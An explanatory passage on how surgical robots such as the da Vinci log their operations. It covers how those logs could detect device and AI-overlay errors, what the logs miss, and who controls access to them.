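MAUDE has no count of the operations in which nothing went wrong, but the robots' own data can provide one. Intuitive (2023) tells hospitals that its system records information on the arms' movements and measures the stapler's motion more than 1,000 times a second. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) describes research in which a surgeon named Paciotti used the company's database to study alerts, abandoned operations and conversions in all 1,835,192 operations with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. That is more operations than Alemzadeh and colleagues covered in 14 years of US surgery.

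Logs can also help people in the operating room. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) used operating-room recordings and the service history of da Vinci Xi systems to find the most common malfunctions. They wrote a checklist for clearing them without outside help and tested it in a randomised trial with 31 surgeons and trainees in simulated operations.

Storage is no obstacle. If the gallbladder robot records 50 signals 1,000 times a second at four bytes each, a 50-minute operation produces about 600 megabytes. A year's 12,500 operations would produce about 7.5 terabytes. Video would take far more space, but the maker could keep only the minute around each clip and cut.

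The most useful log entry for the overlay is the distance between its mark and where the surgeon places the clip. A surgeon who ignores a wrong mark and clips the correct duct will rarely file a report, but the log would record the disagreement. Experts could then review the video to find out whether the software or the surgeon was right. The log would also help detect a change at a single hospital, such as a rise in the share of operations where the overlay draws no mark from the usual one in seven to one in three. The cause may be a new light source or a different mix of patients.

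Logs can miss failures, as the stapler recall showed. The robot recorded a completed firing because the stapler's mechanism had finished moving, but its sensors could not detect whether the staples had closed the vessel. Similarly, the overlay's log will contain the mark's position but not the bile duct's. If the surgeon trusts a wrong mark and clips there, the clip's position will match the mark's and the log will look normal. To find those cases, the maker would have to link its logs to hospital records of later bile duct repairs.

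The maker usually holds the robot's logs, and outside researchers need its permission to see them. A hospital's access depends largely on its contract. The FDA can ask a maker for more information about a reported event, but it does not routinely receive data from every robot, and the public sees only what appears in reports or papers. Some surgeons may object to a detailed record of their movements because an employer or a lawyer could use it against them. Others will want the record because it could show that an arm moved without a command.

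If only the maker can access a surgical robot's logs, the company whose device may have caused an injury also holds the best evidence of what happened. A hospital can partly solve this problem when it buys the robot by requiring a copy of the logs after every operation, in a format it can read without the maker's software.
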